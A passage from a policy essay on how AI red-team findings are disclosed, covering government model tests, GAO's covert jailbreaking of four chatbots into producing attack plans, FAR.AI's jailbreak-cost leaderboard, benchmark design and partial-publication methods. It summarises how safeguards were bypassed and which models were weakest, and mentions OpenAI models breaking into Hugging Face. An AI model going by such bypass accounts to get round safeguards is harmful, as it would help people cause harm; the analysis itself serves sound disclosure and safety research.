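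The NSA's position weakens the process for both kinds of attack, because the agency runs the secretariat and also gains a great deal from keeping flaws secret. Since June 2026, its director has also decided which AI models are powerful enough for special government review.

The three researchers might therefore hesitate to send everything to the government first. Their attack code exploits a real flaw in another program, and officials use the equities process to decide whether to tell a program's maintainers about such a flaw. If the researchers report it to the maintainers first, officials don't have to make that decision.

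### The NSA's test of Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate banking committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He meant Anthropic's Mythos model, and he attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave AP a narrower account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Glasswing, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

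The senator's verb implied that Mythos had broken into the systems, which is different from finding flaws in them. His sentence also left out who was running the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider got in. The more dramatic version had spread faster, and someone who saw it without the context could easily have believed that an AI model had attacked the United States.

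The official's version may be incomplete too. It leaves open whether the model exploited the flaws later, how many systems it examined and whether "almost all" was right. The official was anonymous and had an obvious reason to make the result sound less alarming. Warner, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was repeating what he said a general had told him, and he wanted to show why the government should have to evaluate frontier models before release. Rudd may have meant "broke into" literally or used the words loosely.

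Warner disclosed that the weaknesses existed and gave an inflated, or at least unexplained, measure of their severity. He was right not to disclose the affected systems or the method. But the severity most needed context, and nobody who could supply it was willing to speak publicly.

The NSA had good reasons to withhold details. Classified networks are slow to repair, and an adversary with a comparable model would like to know which ones to try. Even the word "hours" might encourage it. But once Warner had said that much at a public hearing, the NSA could have confirmed that the test was authorised, that finding a flaw is not the same as using it, and that nobody outside the exercise had gained access, if this was true. An adversary would have learned very little from that statement, but the public had to wait twelve days for one anonymous source.

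### The NIST exercise of October 2024

Civil testers have less to protect, so what they don't disclose needs more explanation. In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers attacked several systems, including Meta's language model Llama, Synthesia's avatar generator, the AI model-building platform Anote, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Company representatives attended.

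The teams used NIST's own framework of AI risks and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* gives the example of Llama, which shared information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants got other systems to leak personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found that some categories in the framework were too vague to use.

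NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected the cause was the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

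None of these reasons is about security. Most come from unnamed people, and the accounts differ somewhat, but if officials had worried that the report would help attackers, someone would presumably have mentioned it. The companies were present and could have started on fixes that week. NIST could also have removed the working prompts and published the rest, as Anthropic did when it described the government's attacks on its classifiers.

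The report's most useful finding may have been that NIST's own categories are too vague to test against. That finding would have helped every organisation that uses the framework, without helping attackers. A jailbreak in Marathi, by contrast, matters only until Meta fixes it, though it matters for longer on downloaded copies. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for this sort of red teaming and for a revision of the framework, and the people who revised it had a better claim than most to see what the 40 researchers had learned.

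### CAISI stops publishing assessments

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The web page with the announcement was gone within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that an error message appeared in its place, and later a link to CAISI's home page, with no explanation. NIST's announcement is still available on a press-release site. It gives the number of evaluations and names the TRAINS Taskforce, through which testers from across the government take part.

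In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's unnamed sources said that White House officials had also ordered the May announcement removed. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

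One reason the sources gave was that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluating models, which is reasonable when a model can find flaws in classified networks. The other was that Cairncross and his allies wanted control, as some officials thought. Those officials were also annoyed that the order created a new group to do work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the centre's power.

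Security doesn't explain the page's removal very well. The announcement had named three companies and described an arrangement, and anyone who wanted a copy could still get one after it was taken down a few days later. The halt to the assessments is harder to judge. If an assessment showed that an American model was good at hacking, a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose which model to steal, and criminals could use it to choose which one to jailbreak. An assessment that compares a released model with its competitors seldom gives them such help, because anyone with an account can run similar tests. A short pause while officials wrote new rules would also have been normal.

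Congress was asking about the halt in August, and the centre still hadn't resumed its regular assessments by November, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. One director left after a few days in April, his successor resigned after some months, and the head of NIST was filling in. By then there may have been no plan behind the silence, since an acting director with another full-time job has little reason to sign a report that could anger the White House.

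CAISI hasn't gone completely quiet. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre to test how models handle requests with both good and bad uses. Scale ran about 30 models on it and reported that they were right about half the time, and that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test data stays private so that models can't learn it. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives somebody, and "SI" is the administration's term for AI.)

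By late 2026 CAISI was still publishing methods, and its partner had published results, but CAISI had stopped publishing its own assessments of named models. Outsiders can use the methods to run their own tests, but not to learn what the government found when it tested an unreleased model with the safeguards off. In the United States, only the government, the companies and their contractors can test models in that state.

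### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Politico had published a nearly identical draft on 22 May. Three parts of the order affect what happens to findings.

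First, it creates a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The process sets a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A voluntary review framework also lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which is earlier than news reports generally imply by describing this as a review before public release. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence, but the Commerce Department used different powers to impose export controls on Fable 5 ten days later.

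The third part is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration set up in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It brings together agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to look for flaws, check that they are real, and decide which to patch first. The order gives it no role in approving models, although some coverage of the Fable 5 dispute suggested it had one. It more closely resembles CERT/CC, except that the NSA, which has its own uses for unpatched flaws, helps run it. The order doesn't specify how the clearinghouse relates to the equities process, so participants would have good reason to ask whether a flaw they submit could go before the Equities Review Board.

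The classified benchmark is the part of the order with the best case for secrecy. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The government's questions, like DualChem's, would also be less useful if developers could train on them.

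Hickok objects to the arrangements around the benchmark. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but their engineers may not if they lack clearances, and neither will the security staff of a power company that might face the attacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without clearances could use, and the NSA could partly solve the engineers' problem by doing the same for cyberattacks. Congress would need only a few pages a year, giving the number of models reviewed, how many crossed the threshold and how long the reviews took.

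### The records dispute

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It had discussed the text with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't plan to release it. The benchmark was classified but the framework was not, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson explaining that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

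Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and it sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials are choosing which companies may release their models and which customers get them, without oversight. The order's text gives officials less power than that, because participation is voluntary. But a developer that had seen Fable 5 disappear for more than two weeks might not feel free to decline.

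The government at first seemed willing to cooperate, and by mid-September it had handed over 132 pages, though Marcus (2026) called the revelation "very" partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

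A government that withholds records in such a case has to list them and say which exemption it claims for each. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
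| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The list lets readers roughly separate the reasons for withholding records. The government withholds the draft order because it contains internal legal discussion, as governments often do with drafts, and doesn't claim that it is a security risk. But the government also identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework, so the public can't read the legal basis for the security programme.

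Whether to name the trusted partners is harder to decide. The government says that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Publishing them would also show attackers which organisations have early access to the best hacking models, and so where they might steal them. But Protect Democracy suspects that officials could favour companies they like, and the names are the best evidence of whether they do. The government could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and show the names to a congressional committee.

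The case for withholding the framework is the weakest. To use the national security exemption, the government has to show that the document is properly classified, and in August it was reportedly unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter rules, so a later classification may be lawful. The government also says it can't release any part of the seven pages separately, which is hard to believe when a published order already gives the document's purpose, participants and 30-day limit. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", but knowing whom a developer has to call and how many days the review takes wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. If the seven pages contain the threshold for covered models, the government could black out that paragraph.

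A writer for Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. He argues that the framework gives the government a head start on what is coming, which is useful for both attack and defence and which a government would keep private anyway. In his view it can't certify a model as safe, because nobody knows how to do that yet. This seems a fair description of how the government benefits, but it weakens the claim that the review protects the public, which is partly how officials have presented it. A head start for the NSA may be worth having, but the public should then know that the review does not certify a model as safe.

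Confidentiality also helps civil testers get access. Developers hand over unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and they would probably stop if a competitor could request the results under the Freedom of Information Act. The order therefore promises to protect their intellectual property and limit disclosure. CAISI has also looked for technical solutions, and in March 2026 it began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping the data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). These concerns justify withholding a company's test results until the model is released, and perhaps some details permanently, but they are a poor reason to withhold the rules of the review, which belong to no company.

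Secrecy about the rules also makes it harder for outsiders to work out what went wrong after an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, people without access to the framework, including most members of Congress, couldn't tell whether a government review had missed the danger, hadn't happened yet, or didn't cover that kind of model. As far as Bot Mutiny could establish, no court had ruled on the exemptions by early November.

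### What UK AISI still publishes

UK AISI has continued to publish throughout. In 2026 it disclosed its own agents' attempts on real organisations within about a week of the test runs, and it published its cyber result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

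That could mean that CAISI found nothing worth listing, that the government didn't want its findings mentioned, or that it gave its results to officials and not to the companies. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Fable 5 model days before the model went offline, and to have had little influence on what happened next. An agency whose results stay inside the government gets no public credit for good work, which makes it harder to argue for a larger budget.

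The British institute also has close ties to intelligence agencies, so distance from them doesn't fully explain the difference. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. It publishes success rates and the time an attack took, but leaves out working prompts and most details of its hardest tests. This is some evidence that an agency can work closely with intelligence services, protect its methods and still tell the public how dangerous a model is.

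The comparison between UK AISI and CAISI has limits. UK AISI mostly tests models from American companies, so it has no national champion to protect and no export policy that depends on its results. It has several times CAISI's funding and staff. It also had its government's support all year, while CAISI lost a director because the White House disliked his former employer. Openness may also have drawbacks that aren't visible yet, if developers decide to avoid testers who publish.

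Before the three researchers send anything to either institute, they could ask whether and how soon it will pass the jailbreak to the developer, and whether anyone will tell them what happened to it. UK AISI can probably answer both questions. In late 2026, CAISI's staff might want to answer but have to ask someone at the White House first, so the researchers should send the developer its own copy on the same day.

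## Publishing part of a finding

Once the developer and the institutes have the report, the three researchers still have to decide what to tell everyone else. They could publish nothing or everything, but red teams often publish only part of a finding. Withholding details from attackers also withholds them from readers who want to know whether the claim is true.

### Between silence and full publication

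| Option | What the team withholds | What readers can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every layer, until a set date | Anything before that date, and sometimes the original result afterwards |
| Removing the method | The steps and exact wording, usually with the output | Whether the jailbreak works when somebody else tries it |
| Aggregate results | Individual outputs | Whether the answers counted as harmful really were, and whether one subject produced most of them |
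| Unnamed systems | The affected system | Whether a product they use has the flaw, and whether the tester favoured one company |
| Vetted access | The method and output, except from approved readers | Whatever the approved readers saw, and whether the approval process kept critics out |
| Private test set | The questions, which are part of the method | Whether the questions are fair, relevant or hard |

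A delay is the easiest restriction to defend because it is temporary. But by the time readers see the result, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, in which case nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the old version.

Removing the method from a red-team report, as NIST could have done with its unpublished one, matters little to a customer who only wants to know how far to trust a safeguard, but much more to a researcher who wants to know why it failed.

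An aggregate result can hide where a model fails. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 500 test questions, with 50 questions on each of ten subjects. Those answers might be spread evenly, five per subject, or they might all be on one subject. The total is 10% either way, but in the second case the model has no working safeguard for that subject.

Leaving out the weak model's name leaves its customers unaware of the weakness and casts suspicion on every developer in the sample. Sharing the full record only with vetted readers lets them use it, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and each approved reader is one more person who could leak it.

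### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four commercial AI platforms without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) combines several kinds of partial publication.

GAO picked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms. It chose two scenarios with advice from experts: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and gave each platform a letter from A to D.

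All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but investigators got past the safeguards with common jailbreak techniques. Each platform supplied information usable in an attack, including specific targets, in under 12 hours. GAO checked what it safely could through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. The plans did contain errors, including a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

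GAO withheld the prompts, jailbreak techniques and attack instructions so that nobody could repeat the exercise. It named the four chatbots but labelled their results by letter, so readers can't tell which results belong to which chatbot. It blacked out parts of one plan's timeline and altered an image made by another platform. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then, all four companies said they had improved their products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

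Random assignment prevented GAO from giving a favoured company the easier scenario, but it couldn't make the platforms comparable, because each faced only one scenario. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests didn't support comparisons, captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance. Investigators succeeded in all four tests, but a true success rate of only 47% would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

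Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline, a comparison with what the same people could have found without a model. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet GAO wrote in its published summary that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about speed needs the comparison that GAO didn't make. Capability gain, which has the most influence on the severity scales, is therefore still unknown for all four platforms.

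OpenAI raised a different problem, saying the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, and FedScoop reports that the company thought three of its model's answers fell short of its policies. Those three answers could be enough for a plan or could be minor lapses. Readers would need the transcripts to tell which, but GAO had good reason not to print them. An independent reviewer could have read them and stated how much of each plan came from the model.

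The case for withholding details from developers is much weaker. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic, in an October letter, asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Leaving the method out of a public report does little harm if the developer gets it privately, but otherwise the omission delays the fix.

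### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the testing organisation Adam Gleave runs, made almost the opposite choice about what to publish. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names four models and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each.

FAR.AI started with more than 60 jailbreak techniques that anyone could already read about, and added a few of its own. Its software combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an expert had guided, and ran all of these against each model. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the counts:

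| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the guided ones. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software, so a skilled attacker might pay less.

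The zeros don't rule out jailbreaks. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked on a model, a run of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI also chose not to test adaptive attacks, the hardest kind, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. UK AISI needed only hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that a model with no jailbreak on it isn't certified secure.

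Attackers could use the leaderboard to choose a model, though a determined attacker probably gains little from it. If the estimates are right, somebody willing to spend $1,200 could try all four models at $300 each and find the two weak ones without help. The ranking is more useful to somebody who would have given up after two refusals. FAR.AI points out that some of the working combinations used material that can be found in about fifteen minutes of searching, so even that attacker might make progress once they knew which models to try.

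FAR.AI replies that the gap is fixable and that public comparison pushes developers with weak defenses to fix it. Every weakness it found involves a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Private reporting was a weak alternative because neither Google nor SpaceXAI had a good channel for reporting jailbreaks. Unlike a private email, a published ranking gives customers and government buyers a reason to ask questions.

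There is still little evidence that such pressure works. SpaceXAI told GAO in the autumn that it had improved every layer of its technology since the spring, but it might have done so without a leaderboard. Gray Swan published a broader ranking in December 2026, and its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 models came first in that ranking for resisting prompt injection. FAR.AI tried different attacks, so this result doesn't show that Google responded to the July figures.

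Naming the models still seems right because the techniques were already public, FAR.AI withheld some attacks, and users of the weak models could act on the news. The argument would be much weaker for a technique that no developer had seen. FAR.AI also does testing work for OpenAI, whose model did well, so it helps that the technical report explains how the ranking works and lets others check it.

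GAO was right to leave the names out. It had given different tasks to different platforms, and readers would have treated four named results as a ranking despite any caveats. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model, which makes a named comparison fair.

### FORTRESS and the private half of a test

A test set can also be partly public. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests safeguards using only unclassified information. It covers political violence, crime and fraud, and weapons capable of mass harm. It leaves out offensive cyber operations, partly because the team couldn't set an objective threshold for risk.

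Experienced red teamers wrote 500 adversarial prompts for the public set. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Each also has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains specific, usable help. Three language models answer these questions about each response, and the majority decides. Their verdicts matched those of human judges about 89% of the time.

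Before releasing the full public set, including the prompts, Knight and colleagues showed their findings and data to the developers. They acknowledged that the set could help people misuse models, but decided that the benefit to defenders was worth the risk. Scale AI's *Fortress* reports that the whole collection contains more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, so Scale has withheld roughly half.

Scale withholds the private half so that developers can't train on it. If a model did well on the public prompts and badly on the private ones, Scale would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained on the public half. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public prompts, but must take Scale's word that the private ones are similar.

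Because the test uses only unclassified information, a team without clearances could write it and any laboratory can run it. Others can also reuse the design. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless prompts in the same way across 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings. But a good score doesn't show that a model would withhold classified information. The test also uses single messages, so it misses jailbreaks that take a whole conversation.

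FORTRESS also gives a rough measure of what an attacker gains by choosing among models. Among the 26 models in its 2025 results, the weakest had a risk score of 78 out of 100. An attacker who could pick the worst model for each prompt would have reached 89. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing the single weakest model, which a ranking identifies.

### How a partial report can be credible

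A developer can mislead readers more easily with a partial report than with a complete one. It could publish only the tests its model passed, or test only with the safeguards on, and blame the omissions on security. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) notes that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

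STREAM is a standard for reporting how well models do on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to inform, and what result would count as worrying
- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version of the model it tested, and with which safeguards
- how the model did, over how many runs and with how much uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible
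- what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, and who disagreed

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or none. Few require dangerous detail. A report can state that a test had 48 questions, that it was run ten times and that the safeguards were off, and none of these details would help anybody make a weapon.

The standard lets developers withhold sensitive details in two ways. They can black out most of an example question, leaving enough to show how hard it is. The standard's own specimen hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but shows how many steps are missing, roughly how many words they took up, and that the question was of about average difficulty. Developers can also give the missing details to an independent party, such as a national institute, which then makes a statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no points for the omission.

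STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A clear report could get full marks even if the model was dangerous or the test was poor. The first version covers fixed sets of questions, not red teaming, though a red team could use most of its list.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with national institutes, so independent review is practical. But the reviewer also has to be credible. Readers learn little from a statement that an independent expert has seen the evidence unless they also know who chose and paid the expert, what the expert saw, whether the expert reran anything, and whether the expert was free to publish a disagreement. For example, Katie Moussouris gave readers an informed opinion of Amazon's report, but Anthropic had picked her.

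A reviewer can check a red team's claim by reading a random sample of its transcripts, and the rest can stay on the offline machine. Suppose a red team says that 400 of its transcripts contain harmful answers, and a reviewer reads 30 of them chosen at random and agrees about all 30. If 10% of the 400 didn't contain harmful answers, the sample would have only about a 4% chance of including none of them (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

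### Proving later what the team knew earlier

A team can also prove when it knew something, without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic commitment. The team makes the commitment with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover a file from its string.

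To commit to a message m, the team picks a long random number r, joins the two, and publishes the hash:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Later the team reveals r and m. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches c, the team can't have changed the message since publishing c.

If the three researchers hashed only the words "31 of 40", a reader could hash "0 of 40", "1 of 40" and so on, and find the match within 41 tries. Putting a random number in front makes that search infeasible.

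A commitment can settle an argument about who found a jailbreak first. It can also show that a team set its pass mark before seeing the results, which STREAM asks reports to state. The team can open the commitment privately to a reviewer, who confirms that the file matches the public string. If the team commits to each layer separately, it can reveal the severity next month and the method in two years or not at all.

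The proof shows only that the text existed by a certain date, and that date has to come from somewhere the team can't edit. The text may still be wrong. A dishonest team could also commit to ten contradictory severity ratings and open only the one that turned out to be right. To rule this out, the team should list all its commitments on the subject in one place.

### Two older attempts

Cryptographers argued over partial secrecy long before AI developers did. By the late 1970s the NSA feared that university research on codes would help foreign governments protect their messages or break American ones. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 proposed a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to remove or change material. An author who objected could have an advisory committee review the dispute, and would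 remain free to publish even if the committee sided with the NSA.

One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had put one of his inventions under a secrecy order a few years earlier, and he thought restraints would damage research that the public needed. The scheme was also awkward for both sides because the NSA often couldn't explain a request without giving away a secret, and authors could tell from the request which page mattered. Some researchers did submit papers, but review stayed voluntary, and open research on cryptography went on to protect ordinary online payments.

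Voluntary review before publication seems worth copying for AI jailbreaks, but with a deadline and a reviewer other than the NSA. The NSA had an interest in other countries using weak codes, much as it now has an interest in software staying unpatched. Authors would give up little by submitting papers to a body with less to gain from such weaknesses, provided they can publish if it hasn't replied within 30 days.

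A harder case came thirty years later, in 2011, after two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but by then it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

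This plan removed the method from the published papers but gave vetted readers access to it, because laboratories that track bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for. Nobody managed to set up a workable system for deciding who should get the details and delivering them across borders. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the board read revised manuscripts, heard new information about the risks and benefits, and changed its advice. It backed the American paper unanimously and the Dutch one by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within about three months.

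The board's reversal shows that redaction depends on someone having already built a channel for sharing the missing part, not that redaction was a mistake. This is easier for AI red teams because the people who most need a jailbreak's wording usually work for one developer, or a handful, while the people who needed the flu data worked in laboratories around the world. A jailbreak also loses most of its value after a good fix, whereas a list of mutations stays dangerous. When a jailbreak yields biological instructions, those instructions resemble the flu papers much more closely than the jailbreak itself does.

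### A disclosure by the three researchers

Suppose the developer has fixed the three researchers' jailbreak and the ninety days are over. The maintainers of the other program have released a patch for the flaw that the attack code exploits. An ordinary scanner had missed that flaw, but a freely available model found it in 2 of 20 attempts. The team could publish a two-page notice, covering the layers like this:

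- existence: The notice states that a jailbreak got past the cyber safeguards of a commercial model, and gives the dates on which the team found it, reported it and learned of the fix.
- severity: The jailbreak worked on 31 of 40 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 62% to 88%. The notice includes the scanner and the free model's results, even though they make the finding look less impressive, because without them nobody can judge the capability gain. It also says that the team tested one piece of attack code and no more.
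- the affected system: The team names the developer, the model and the version. It says that it didn't test other companies' models, so that readers don't assume they are safe.
- the method: One sentence describes the type of attack. The exact wording stays with the team, the developer and one outside reviewer. The notice prints a commitment to the wording, which the team had posted on the day it reported the jailbreak, and a signed statement from the reviewer, who reran the jailbreak on the old version while it was still available.
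- the output: The team publishes none of it. The transcripts stay in encrypted storage, and the maintainers' own advisory tells users which flaw to patch.

Before publishing, the team could give the draft to a skilled colleague who has never seen the method and ask them to rebuild the jailbreak in an afternoon, using a test copy of the old version if the developer will provide one. If the colleague succeeds, the team should cut the sentence about the method first, because the developer already has the details and most other readers don't need them.

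## The arguments for and against publication

In their draft notice, the three researchers name the model and give the success rate but leave out the wording of the jailbreak. One critic could object that criminals will learn from the notice which model to try, and another that hardly anyone can check the findings. Each objection is part of a longer argument, and some premises in these arguments are much easier to defend than others.

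### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that publication gives capable people an attack they wouldn't otherwise have, and that they will use it before defenders respond, causing grave damage.

The first premise draws on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, when a skilled person could work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because drawing attention to it can show an adversary which of the many ways of doing harm are worth trying.

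The wording of the jailbreak is a data hazard, and a sentence describing the type of attack is an idea hazard. Naming the model is mostly an attention hazard. The premise is therefore strongest for the wording. Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of these hazards or weigh them against the benefits of information, so his account shows that publication can add attackers but not how many.

The second premise is true of some flaws. In April 2026 a team published a flaw in the Linux kernel, along with a short script that gave an attacker full control of almost any Linux system. Iranian attackers were using it within days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. But attackers ignore most published flaws. The security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them, according to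 *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026). Among all exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. In about 23% of cases the attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so publication can't have caused all of those attacks.

It is easy to claim that publishing a jailbreak would cause grave harm, but that harm is hard to measure, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. The risk of grave harm can also be an argument for publication. If a jailbreak could help somebody kill thousands of people, publishing it is dangerous, but keeping it secret is also dangerous if that lets the developer leave it unfixed for a year.

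People most often take the fourth premise for granted. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, so they could prepare patches together. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before anyone had a patch ready. Trying to suppress a secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

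### The case for openness

People who favour publishing a flaw argue that attackers will find it anyway, that publicity leads to fixes, that other developers learn from it, and that the public can check safety claims.

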